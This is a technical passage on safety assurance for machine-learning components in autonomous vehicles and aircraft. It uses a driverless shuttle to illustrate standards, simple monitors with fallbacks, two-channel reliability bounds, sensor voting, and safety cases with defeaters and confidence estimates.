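Standards bodies and regulators have mostly responded by extending their existing processes. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 at the end of 2024. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle, specify and check the data, analyse the component's insufficiencies and their causes, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the component in service.

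The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), gives more detail on how to build such an argument. It has six stages, and for the shuttle they would go roughly like this:

1. The team establishes what the network contributes to each hazard and in which operational design domain.
2. It writes requirements for the network, such as a maximum miss rate for people at each distance and in each kind of light.
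3. It specifies the data. They have to be relevant to the street, complete enough to cover the domain, accurately labelled and balanced between the situations that matter.
4. It trains the network and records the reasons for its choices.
5. People who did not train the network test it on data that the developers have not seen.
6. The team installs the network in the shuttle and checks that it still meets its requirements with the real camera and computer.

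At every stage the team has to produce evidence and explain why it is enough. Lloyd's Register Foundation lists AMLAS as one of three frameworks behind a broader York method for AI safety. Another covers autonomous systems in complex environments, and the third covers ethics. Separate frameworks make sense because a network can meet all its requirements and still be part of a shuttle that blocks ambulances.

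AMLAS improves on conventional traceability. A reviewer still can't trace a requirement to the network, but she can trace it to the data and from there to the test results. She can ask why there are 600 pictures of wheelchairs and none of crutches. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (2025), also from York, argues that even when models reportedly match human experts, justified confidence in the safety of the whole system is needed. AMLAS can't supply the number at which data become "complete". The team has to argue for that itself, and the unknown scenarios of ISO 21448 make that difficult.

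### Rules for learned components in aircraft

Aviation is moving more slowly, and its regulators are also adapting existing principles instead of replacing them. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA says it intends to proceed in small steps, starting where the risk is low. It separates AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that goes on learning in use. Only the first kind fits the existing idea of approving a fixed design. Morris and Brat at NASA are working with the FAA and others on changes to ARP4754B and ARP4761A, the industry guides to developing aircraft systems and assessing their safety.

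SAE International, which publishes those two guides, and EUROCAE have been drafting a separate standard for machine learning since 2019, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It is meant to do for trained models roughly what DO-178C does for written programs, and the drafts focus on models that stop learning before delivery.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed plans. Their central idea is learning assurance, the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The definition closely follows that of development assurance for conventional systems. Developers have to manage the data, the training and the transfer of the trained model to the aircraft's computer as separate steps, and verify each one. They also have to show that the model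 is robust and that it generalises, meaning that it performs well on data not used in training. As with DO-178C, none of this work yields a failure rate.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, which contain general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of 10 September 2026. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

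The November proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026, EASA released a new version of its concept paper, which extends its work to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and what it calls Level 3, or advanced automation. At Level 3, the person responsible may supervise from a distance or may not be present at all. An aircraft that flew the way our shuttle drives would be Level 3. EASA has published concepts for such aircraft but has not yet proposed rules.

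## System designs that reduce what must be proved

Nobody can show that the shuttle's neural network will detect every pedestrian, but the team can design the shuttle so that its safety depends less on the network. Complicated software does the driving, and a much simpler system takes over when that software is about to cause harm. The team then has to prove a great deal about the simple system but much less about the driving software.

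### A simple system in reserve

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture, which gives a machine two controllers. The main controller performs well but is hard to verify, so it is backed up by a less capable one that is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. The engineers calculate a recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. The complex controller runs the machine while it is well inside this region. A switch must transfer control to the simple controller slightly before the machine reaches the edge, because the machine keeps moving during the transfer.

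For automated vehicles, engineers often divide the work among a doer, a checker and a fallback. On the shuttle:

- The doer is the existing driving software, including the neural network.
- The checker is a small program on its own computer. Ten times a second, it reads the distance to the nearest object ahead from a laser scanner, and the shuttle's speed from a radar pointed at the road. (Wheel-speed sensors would read zero if the wheels locked on wet leaves.)
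- The fallback applies the second brake circuit until the shuttle stops, and holds it there until the supervisor releases it.

The checker only has to detect that something solid is too close, a condition engineers can write as a formula. It doesn't have to recognise pedestrians, so a classification that keeps changing, as it did in Tempe, would not affect it.

BMW sells a car with a similarly designed system, Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW and its partners assessed it. A "comfort channel" combines data from all the sensors and normally drives the car. Separate safety checks each use a single sensor, and if at least two of them find a violation, the car switches to a safe fallback path.

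### When the checker has to brake

For a stationary obstacle, Werling and colleagues calculate the safe distance as

d = v²/(2a) + vT + m

where v is the speed, a the deceleration, T the delay before the brakes act and m a margin for errors. The shuttle decelerates at 4 m/s². The delay is 0.35 seconds: up to 0.1 for the next check, 0.05 to calculate and switch, and 0.2 for the brakes to respond. The team chooses a margin of one metre.

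| Speed | Braking | Delay | Margin | Checker brakes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 6.0 m | 2.4 m | 1 m | 9.5 m |
| 15 km/h | 2.2 m | 1.5 m | 1 m | 4.6 m |
| 5 km/h | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 1 m | 1.7 m |

These distances are the edge of the recoverable region, with an allowance for the switch. The checker should rarely have to act. For example, if the network reports a pedestrian at 15 metres, the doer can stop two metres short of her by braking at about 2.5 m/s², and the distance stays above the checker's limit throughout.

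A program that compares two measurements with a formula is small enough to prove correct for every input, but the proof would not cover the assumption about the brakes. If wet leaves halve the deceleration, the checker still acts at 9.5 metres and the shuttle hits the obstacle at about 16 km/h. The team could put 2 m/s² into the formula instead, but at 25 km/h the checker would then brake at 15.5 metres, before the network had to report anyone. A better solution is to limit the shuttle to 18 km/h in the wet, where the safe distance is 9 metres.

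### The two-channel bound

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) calculate how much a simple second system can add to a safety claim. They start with a reactor that either of two channels can shut down, as at Sizewell B. Channel A is complicated and fails with probability p when the reactor needs to shut down, an event they call a demand. Channel B is simple and has probability q of containing a fault that could ever make it fail. q is one minus the probability of perfection, the term used earlier for strict development.

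1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. B can fail only if it contains a fault. To be cautious, suppose that a faulty B fails every time A does.
3. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is faulty, which is P(A fails, if B is faulty) × q.
4. Whether B is faulty is a fixed fact about B, the same on every demand. For a known p, it reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this one, so P(A fails, if B is faulty) is simply p.

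The system therefore fails on a demand with probability at most p × q.

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs would be wrong, because the programs tend to fail on the same difficult demands, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The bound avoids this problem because step 2 already assumes the worst case for how the failures coincide.

The software channel at Sizewell B has about 100,000 lines of code, and its probability of failure on demand was required to be no worse than 10⁻³. If there is a 10⁻² probability that a simple second channel contains any fault that could make it fail, the probability that both channels fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵. Testing can support the 10⁻³ figure, and analysis of a small design might support the 10⁻² figure.

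But p and q are not known exactly, and an assessor's opinions about them may be linked. If A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor should also worry about B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that something common to both channels defeats them, and cautiously assume that the system then always fails:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q

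They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about shared causes. With p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸ but leave the total at about 10⁻⁵. After a certain point, looking for shared weaknesses therefore makes more sense than improving the channels further.

Another approach, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, does not assume that the opinions are independent. The assessor multiplies the claimed bounds and adds the doubts. For example, an assessor who is 95 per cent confident that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 per cent confident that q is too can be at least 85 per cent confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This result is much weaker than it first appears, because it leaves up to a 15 per cent chance that the failure probability is higher than 10⁻⁸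 by an unknown amount.

A requirement shared by both channels can also be wrong. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the bound to computers that must finish calculations by a deadline. The full-featured channel relies on measured running times, and the reduced one on mathematical analysis of the longest time its code could take. They argue that this difference makes even the assessor's opinions about the two channels independent, but only if the deadline is right. If the shuttle team derived its deadline from braking tests on a dry road, both channels could meet it on wet leaves and still brake too late.

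Finding a value for q is also hard. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing the probability that a program is imperfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the analysis to a "quasi-perfect" channel, one that may fail, but so rarely that it hardly matters. Assessors may find quasi-perfection easier to believe than perfection, but they still need evidence for it.

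### What the checker is worth on the street

The shuttle drives continuously, so its team needs a failure rate instead of a probability of failure per demand. Littlewood and Rushby find that a monitored system's rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most the main channel's failure rate times q, plus the failure rate of anything the channel and its monitor share.

Suppose the doer fails to brake once in 10,000 hours, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the checker contains a relevant fault. Ignoring shared failures, the combined failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the SIL 3 limit. Demonstrating the doer's rate with 95 per cent confidence takes 30,000 failure-free hours, or about eight weeks with fifty shuttles. Demonstrating the combined rate by testing the whole shuttle would take the same fleet 150 years.

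The average is somewhat misleading for a fleet, because every shuttle runs the same checker. The fifty doers would fail about twenty times a year in total. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that the checker's design would catch all of these failures, and a 0.1 per cent chance that it would miss some or all of them. Regulators might reasonably view that differently from a steady rate of one missed failure every fifty years.

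Aircraft guidelines already give credit for this kind of design. According to Littlewood and Rushby, ARP4754 suggests that a Level A system can consist of a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor. The strictest assurance work then goes into the monitor, which is the smaller program.

### Three sensors and a vote

The shuttle calculation left out shared failures. If the network and the checker both used the same laser scanner, dirt on its window could make both fail at once. If this happened once in a million hours, the total failure rate would be more than ten times the limit, however good the checker was. Redundant computers do not protect against such failures. In 2008 an Airbus A330 had an accident off Australia because its software handled spikes in the angle-of-attack data badly. Littlewood and Rushby note that this software had no separately designed backup, and that sensor processing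 can be a single point of failure even where the rest of a system is diverse.

Carmakers combine different types of sensor. In an example by Werling and colleagues, a camera, a radar and a lidar (laser scanner) each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. One sensor can then miss a pedestrian, or report one who isn't there, without changing the outcome.

In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for the small sample, the example adds one to each count of misses and two to the number of encounters, so the estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

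p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

If the team tested the system only as a whole, it would need about 100,000 successful stops in a row to reach the same estimate. Voting has therefore reduced the amount of data needed by a factor of 100.

This saving depends entirely on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 defeats the radar and the lidar together. The system then misses about one pedestrian in 9,000, ten times as many as calculated. There is a 90 per cent chance that the 1,000 encounters would include no such case and so would not reveal the problem. A direct estimate that joint misses are as rare as 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ would require about 90,000 encounters without one, which is nearly all the data that voting was supposed to save. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to voting among programs.

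Werling and colleagues know this, and call the calculation a first analysis. They note that radar and lidar, for example, can both have trouble telling a stationary object from its background. In their full method, they estimate each sensor's performance separately for each type of situation, use different training data for each channel, and model conditions such as rain that affect several parts at once. These measures should remove some of the dependence, but only where engineers have identified its cause. They also concede that it is hard to estimate how strongly failures depend on each other when failures are rare.

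The method is more persuasive as a way to find weak designs. In another example, with invented figures, a car in a traffic jam has to avoid a vehicle that sticks out into its lane. The allowed failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, which would take about two million test runs to demonstrate. The engineers instead use a simulation based on measured sensor errors. It predicts serious injuries at more than seven times the human rate, mostly when the car is travelling fast, so they limit how much faster than the next lane the car may drive. An overlooked shared weakness could make the final risk figure wrong, but the speed limit would still be sensible.

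Redundancy doesn't always reduce the work a standard requires. ISO 26262 allows a lower integrity level for redundant parts only if each part meets the safety requirement by itself. No single sensor channel can do that, so Werling and colleagues must develop every channel to the original integrity level. They would like a revised standard to address this.

### The cost of false alarms

A checker can also brake when nothing is wrong. The shuttle's checker makes 144 million comparisons in a year of 4,000 operating hours. If one comparison in a million produces a false alarm, the fleet will make about twenty needless hard stops a day, each of which could throw a standing passenger to the floor.

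The team could make the checker wait for two consecutive readings, which adds another 0.1 seconds, or 0.7 metres of travel at full speed. That would filter out a single bad reading but not steam from a drain, which lasts for several seconds. In the BMW example, filtering causes most of the delay in detecting obstacles, but Werling and colleagues still consider it indispensable for preventing false braking. The team has to choose which kind of error to risk more often. It should record each kind separately, for the reasons given in the earlier section on operating experience.

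Littlewood and Rushby describe two flights that illustrate both sides of this choice. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the one in charge could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. This rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

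On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor's false alarm caused the pilots' main instruments to go blank temporarily while they were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The aircraft, an Airbus A300, was rolling violently. The monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The system reset the connection, which blanked the instruments.

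The monitor on Flight 903 worked as specified, so proving its code correct would not have helped. It treated an unlikely roll rate as a sign of a broken connection, and that sign was unreliable when a reset was most dangerous. For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead of waiting for one to run low. That would give an earlier warning, and a false alarm would only make the pilots check the fuel system.

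### Aircraft cannot stop

In aviation, this approach is known as run-time assurance. Its main standard for uncrewed aircraft is F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM (2021), which covers functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards. A safety monitor tracks the aircraft, and a switch transfers control to a recovery function when the unassured function is about to cross a limit. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the standard's second revision. They come from the FAA, Boeing, the German Aerospace Center and other organisations, so the approach has support beyond universities.

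The standard gives ground collision avoidance as one example. The shuttle's formula also applies here, with height in place of distance. A drone that is descending at 10 m/s, needs half a second to react and can pull up at 5 m/s² will lose 15 metres of height before it levels off (10²/(2 × 5) + 10 × 0.5). The recovery function therefore has to take over before the drone is within 15 metres of the ground.

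The US Air Force has used automatic ground collision avoidance on F-16 fighters since 2014 and credits it with saving at least ten pilots. This is the best evidence from flight that a simple recovery function can work when the main controller fails. But the main controller in those cases was an unconscious or disoriented pilot, not a neural network, and terrain is easier to monitor than traffic because it is mapped and does not move.

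Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests for uncrewed aircraft in cities, in which the safety functions run independently of an unassured autopilot. These functions assess the risk during flight and, if necessary, carry out a contingency plan automatically or through a pilot. Such tests can show that the parts work together, but they cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate.

Someone also has to decide which limits to monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues, 2022) uses the control-based hazard analysis described earlier to derive limits for a neural network that flies aircraft in formation. The monitor has to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. The area limit is easy to express, but a collision limit is harder because the other aircraft can turn, and two monitors might steer their aircraft into each other.

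Analysing the network can show where it needs a monitor. Cofer (2023) reports an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The analysis found that the network always turned its own aircraft away when both aircraft were flying in the same direction and were dangerously close. But it also found a case in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor could guard against this case if the recovery function has a manoeuvre that still works at that distance.

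According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the learned component may still contain surprises, but the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. This is plausible for the shuttle, which can stop. An aircraft has to keep flying after the switch, so its recovery function must also fly it to a safe landing or hand over to something that can. The more the recovery function has to do, the more complex it becomes and the harder it is to argue that it is free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby therefore consider two-channel shutdown systems most appropriate where there is a safe state. In an aircraft, they would use a monitor for subsystems whose work another subsystem can take over.

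### Harms without a simple limit

Even for the shuttle, a single distance limit isn't enough. The shuttle takes about 2.1 seconds to stop from 25 km/h, and a child running at 3 m/s covers more than six metres in that time. To protect the child in every case, the checker would have to brake for anyone within six metres of the shuttle's path, so the shuttle would hardly move on a street with people on the pavement. If the checker instead predicts who will step into the road, it needs much of the same judgement as the software it is meant to check.

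Stopping can also cause harm. If the shuttle blocks the hospital entrance while an ambulance is waiting, every distance is safe, so the checker does not intervene. Preventing this requires rules about where to stop and, sometimes, a decision about which rule takes priority.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers, so that engineers can verify each by a suitable method. For the shuttle, the division might look like this:

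| Layer | Example | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Brake when an object is closer than the safe distance | Tests, simulation, analysis of the controller, monitors |
| Rules | Do not stop across the hospital entrance | Formal tools that examine every decision the rules allow |
| Principles | Letting an ambulance through matters more than keeping to the lane | Formal checks of the priorities, and public debate about what they should be |

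The upper layers have to represent their decisions explicitly, for example as goals, beliefs and intentions, so that an assessor can find out why the system did something. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because this seems the only way to avoid an accident. The first car needs a better map, but the second raises the question of whether avoiding an accident justifies speeding. They note that German law did not allow drivers to exceed the limit even to save a life, so the answer may differ between countries.

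The proposal was a framework with case studies from seven fields, not a finished method. Fisher and colleagues observed that most standards said little or nothing about autonomy, and that nobody could yet turn a written standard into a specification that tools could check. Since then, engineers have made the most progress with reactions, as in BMW's safety checks and the revised ASTM standard. For rules, Fisher and others have encoded some of the British Highway Code's rules on road junctions and used formal tools to check whether a simulated driver follows them. This work is useful but covers a small part of what drivers have to know. Principles are much further from practical use, partly because people disagree about them.

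Separating the layers makes the rules easier to verify, but the rules still depend on what the shuttle perceives. A formal tool could prove that the shuttle clears the entrance whenever it detects an approaching ambulance, but detection would still depend on a learned component.

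## Safety cases and the doubt left in them

The shuttle team now has a hazard analysis, test results, a proof about the checker and records of how it trained the network. It still has to explain why this evidence shows the shuttle is safe enough for passengers, and a safety case sets out that explanation.

DO-178C doesn't require developers to explain why their evidence shows that their software is safe. It lists the evidence to produce and leaves the reasoning about why that evidence should be enough to the committees that wrote the list. This works reasonably well while new products resemble old ones. A regulator couldn't be confident in such a list for something as new as a driverless shuttle, so it has to ask the maker to argue that its evidence is sufficient.

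Accidents have also pushed regulators towards safety cases. In 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation. In 2010, after the run of infusion pump recalls described earlier, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that pump makers submit safety cases too.

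### A short case for the shuttle

In the 1990s, engineers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way to draw such an argument. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller claims support a larger one, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Context and assumptions state what the argument takes as given. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues write in *Combining Software Evidence* that a structured notation lets developers work out why they need each item of evidence and reviewers judge whether the set is complete.

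GSN is normally a diagram, but an indented list can hold the same structure. Here is part of a case for the shuttle, with invented figures:

- Goal 1: The shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers between the station and the hospital.
  - Context: One street, in daylight, with no snow and at most light rain. The limit is 25 km/h, or 18 km/h when a sensor detects rain.
  - Strategy: Argue over each hazard in turn.
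  - Assumption: The hazard analysis found every hazard that matters.
  - Goal 2: The shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian at most once in ten million hours.
    - Strategy: Argue over the driving software, the checker and anything that could defeat both.
    - Goal 2.1: The driving software fails to brake at most once in 20,000 hours.
      - Solution: 60,000 hours on the street, with an attendant aboard, without such a failure.
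    - Goal 2.2: There is at most a one in a thousand chance that the checker contains a relevant fault.
      - Solution: A proof of the program, track tests and a review of the formula.
    - Goal 2.3: Something defeats both at most once in 20 million hours.
      - Solution: An analysis of the brakes, power supplies and sensors they share.
      - Assumption: The brakes achieve 4 m/s² on a dry road and 2 m/s² in rain.
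  - Goal 3: The shuttle rarely brakes hard without reason. (Not yet developed.)
  - Goal 4: The shuttle does not block the hospital entrance. (Not yet developed.)

The driving software and checker together contribute at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and shared causes contribute another 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the total meets the limit of 10⁻⁷. The case is weak at Goal 2.3, on which half of the allowance depends. Testing that goal directly would take 60 million hours, so the team relies on an analysis and an assumption about brakes.

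Real cases are much larger. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a preliminary case for airport surface surveillance that ran to 200 pages. It also reports that GSN is popular among researchers, while industry typically writes its cases as ordinary text, which is easier to produce but can be ambiguous and hard to navigate.

### What a full case has to cover

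Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020. It requires a safety case for vehicles without a human driver. The standard contains long lists of subjects that the case has to address, including perception, machine learning, maintenance, people outside the vehicle and the tools used in development, but it doesn't prescribe a design, a notation or a number of test miles. For many of these subjects, the developer may argue that the subject doesn't apply, but has to record why. An independent assessor then examines the case. UL 4600 therefore brings back checklists, but uses them to find gaps in an argument. For example, a prompt about emergency vehicles might remind a team that it had forgotten ambulances.

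SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), the companion to York's AMLAS method for learned components, provides more of the safety argument and has eight stages. The team defines the operating context, identifies hazardous scenarios, and describes how the system should operate to stay safe. The team then argues that its safety requirements, design and verification are adequate, and that it has dealt with hazardous failures. One stage covers operation outside the intended context, such as what the shuttle does when snow starts to fall halfway to the hospital.

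Waymo published the structure of its case in 2023. The top goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and the company divides hazards into three layers:

- architectural hazards, which come from the vehicle and its hardware and software
- behavioural hazards, which come from how the car drives
- operational hazards, which come from running the service, such as a passenger who doesn't fasten a seat belt

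A separate assessment covers the credibility of the argument and evidence. Once cars are in service, Waymo's crash record provides some of that evidence. Waymo's publications explain the method and give examples, but they only outline the case, so outsiders can't check it.

### The Nimrod and the case for doubt

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had probably leaked during or after air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared between 2001 and 2005. In his 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had been the best opportunity to discover design flaws that had been in the aircraft for decades. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread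 assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years, and found that this assumption had reduced the safety case to paperwork.

Flaws in a safety argument can be hard to see. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three real safety arguments, two from European air traffic management and one for a Swiss nuclear waste store, and found fallacies in all of them. A fallacy doesn't mean the system is unsafe, but it does mean the reviewers accepted the conclusion for a bad reason.

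Leveson raises a more fundamental objection, confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, which is the purpose of a hazard analysis.

The Nimrod case fits her description very well, but the same bias can occur without a safety case. Boeing rated the MCAS hazard under a conventional process and tested it without the warnings most likely to prove the rating wrong. Her objection is therefore strong against a safety case that a team writes to justify a finished design, but weaker against one that the team starts early and other people try to find flaws in.

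Independent review can also fail as a safeguard. On the Nimrod, a representative of QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported signing off the work without having read BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would start from the belief that the system is safe.

### Following one doubt to the top

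Another safeguard is to write the doubts into the case. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that engineers have always worried about whether their arguments hold, but often deal with such worries implicitly. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, which for the shuttle might be:

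| Type | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | Slippery leaves can defeat the driving software and the checker together |
| Undermining | Evidence | All 60,000 hours on the street were between April and September |
| Undercutting | An inference | Goals 2 to 4 could all be true and the shuttle still unsafe, because of a hazard nobody listed |

Bloomfield and Rushby made defeaters central to the method they presented in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Wherever possible, the smaller claims must imply the larger one by strict logic, so that a gap in the reasoning shows up as a missing claim. The team then searches systematically for defeaters. It can answer each one with evidence or a design change, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why it is tolerable. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes this search,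 which includes whole counter-cases arguing for the opposite conclusion, as the method's safeguard against confirmation bias.

In the first defeater in the table, a street sweeper mentions that leaves under the plane trees stay wet until noon in autumn, long after the rain has stopped. The sensor reports no rain by then, so the shuttle drives at 25 km/h, and both the driving software and the checker assume it can brake at 4 m/s². On the wet leaves it can brake at only 2 m/s² and needs 15.5 metres to stop instead of 9.5.

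Suppose someone steps into the shuttle's path once every ten hours, as before. In one encounter in a hundred she appears between 9.5 and 15.5 metres ahead, where the shuttle could stop in time on a dry road but not on leaves. If one encounter in a thousand happens on wet leaves that the rain sensor misses, the rate of these failures is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

That is twenty times the allowance in Goal 2.3 and ten times the limit in Goal 2, so both goals are false and Goal 1 loses its support. The proof, the 60,000 hours and the rest of the evidence are as good as before, but they no longer support the conclusion.

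The team could answer the defeater by applying the wet-road limit of 18 km/h from October to December, whatever the sensor reports, and setting the checker to assume only 2 m/s².

Spilled diesel or wet blossom could still make the road slippery at other times of the year. If this affects one encounter in 100,000, it contributes 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a fifth of the allowance. The team might accept that if the other shared causes fit within the remaining four fifths. But the figure of one in 100,000 needs its own evidence. By the test-time formula, supporting it would take 300,000 representative grip readings with no slippery ones. A thousand readings from the same dry morning would provide little more evidence than a single reading.

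The method worked here because somebody asked the street sweeper about the leaves. Assurance 2.0 requires a team to look for defeaters and deal with those it finds, but the team has to work out for itself whom to ask.

### Can confidence have a number?

A regulator who reads this case might want to know how confident to be in Goal 1. If a Level A argument has to be compelling, as Rushby (2017) points out, the argument for a lower level must be less so, and a number would help show how much less compelling it is.

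Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate how much confidence a safety case justifies. In most of them, the assessor rates each piece of evidence, and the method then combines the ratings up the tree of claims. Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA examined twelve of these proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found little evidence that any of them would give practitioners trustworthy results. The proponents had seldom run controlled experiments or checked their methods against past projects. They usually presented one example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer, and Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques could also give implausible ones.

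Suppose a method averages an assessor's confidence that the team has dealt with each of a shuttle's twenty hazards. The assessor is 99 per cent confident about nineteen of them, but only 10 per cent confident about the twentieth, which is failing to brake for pedestrians. The average is 94.6 per cent, which looks good even though the shuttle will probably hit someone.

Adding up the doubts, as Littlewood and Povyakalo do for two channels, avoids this mistake. The doubts about the twenty hazards add up to 109 per cent, so the method guarantees no confidence, which is the right warning. The more claims an argument has, the more confidence each one needs. With twenty claims at 99 per cent each, the assessor can be at least 80 per cent confident in the top claim. With a hundred such claims, the guarantee disappears, and even if the doubts were independent, the confidence would be only 37 per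 cent (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Bayesian methods can also help assessors judge a single piece of evidence, by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose an assessor thinks the checker's formula is equally likely to be right or wrong for the street. A colleague's review approves 90 per cent of right formulas but also 60 per cent of wrong ones, so a favourable review raises the assessor's confidence from 50 to 60 per cent. If the formula then passes a track test on wet leaves, which 90 per cent of right formulas and 10 per cent of wrong ones would pass, confidence rises to about 93 per cent. A thick report that the team would have produced whether the formula was right or wrong leaves it unchanged. Making these comparisons helps to counter confirmation bias, even if the percentages are only rough.

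According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby expect their method to avoid Graydon and Holloway's criticism. They calculate probabilities only after judging the argument logically valid and its evidence sound, and they use conservative rules such as adding up the doubts. That prevents many absurd results, but the paper points out that it is still hard to get robust numbers for the evidence at the bottom of the tree. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves argue that no single measurement can capture confidence.

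Confidence is also easy to confuse with risk. Suppose the assessor is 94 per cent confident that the shuttle meets its limit, and has no idea how it would behave otherwise. In the worst case, a shuttle that misses its limit always fails to brake, so the chance of failure in the next encounter is 6 per cent, plus a tiny amount for the failures that the limit allows. Nobody believes that the shuttle is that dangerous, but to rule it out the assessor needs some evidence about how bad a shuttle could be if the argument is wrong, such as a record of safe operation.

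The Bayesian case is useful for comparing pieces of evidence and finding which doubt matters most, but much less useful for producing a figure that a regulator could check against a threshold.

### Do safety cases improve judgement?

Many industries rely on safety cases, but there is little evidence about whether they help assessors make better decisions, and few controlled studies exist. The most informative trial would give two groups of experienced assessors the same evidence about a system with known flaws, presented to one group as a safety case and to the other as ordinary reports. Researchers would then count how many flaws each group found and how many assessors in each group approved the system. No such trial appears to have been published.

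*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* draws on structured interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in a safety case. They mostly relied on peer review, checklists and searching for defeaters, and were wary of numerical methods. The interviews are evidence of what practitioners do, but not of whether it works. Researchers also have few real cases to study. Sivakumar and colleagues complain that work on safety cases for machine learning often omits the complete case.

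There is some data on whether experts agree with each other, and it isn't encouraging. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses how two safety experts scored 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. The experts gave separate scores from 0 to 2 for what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered.

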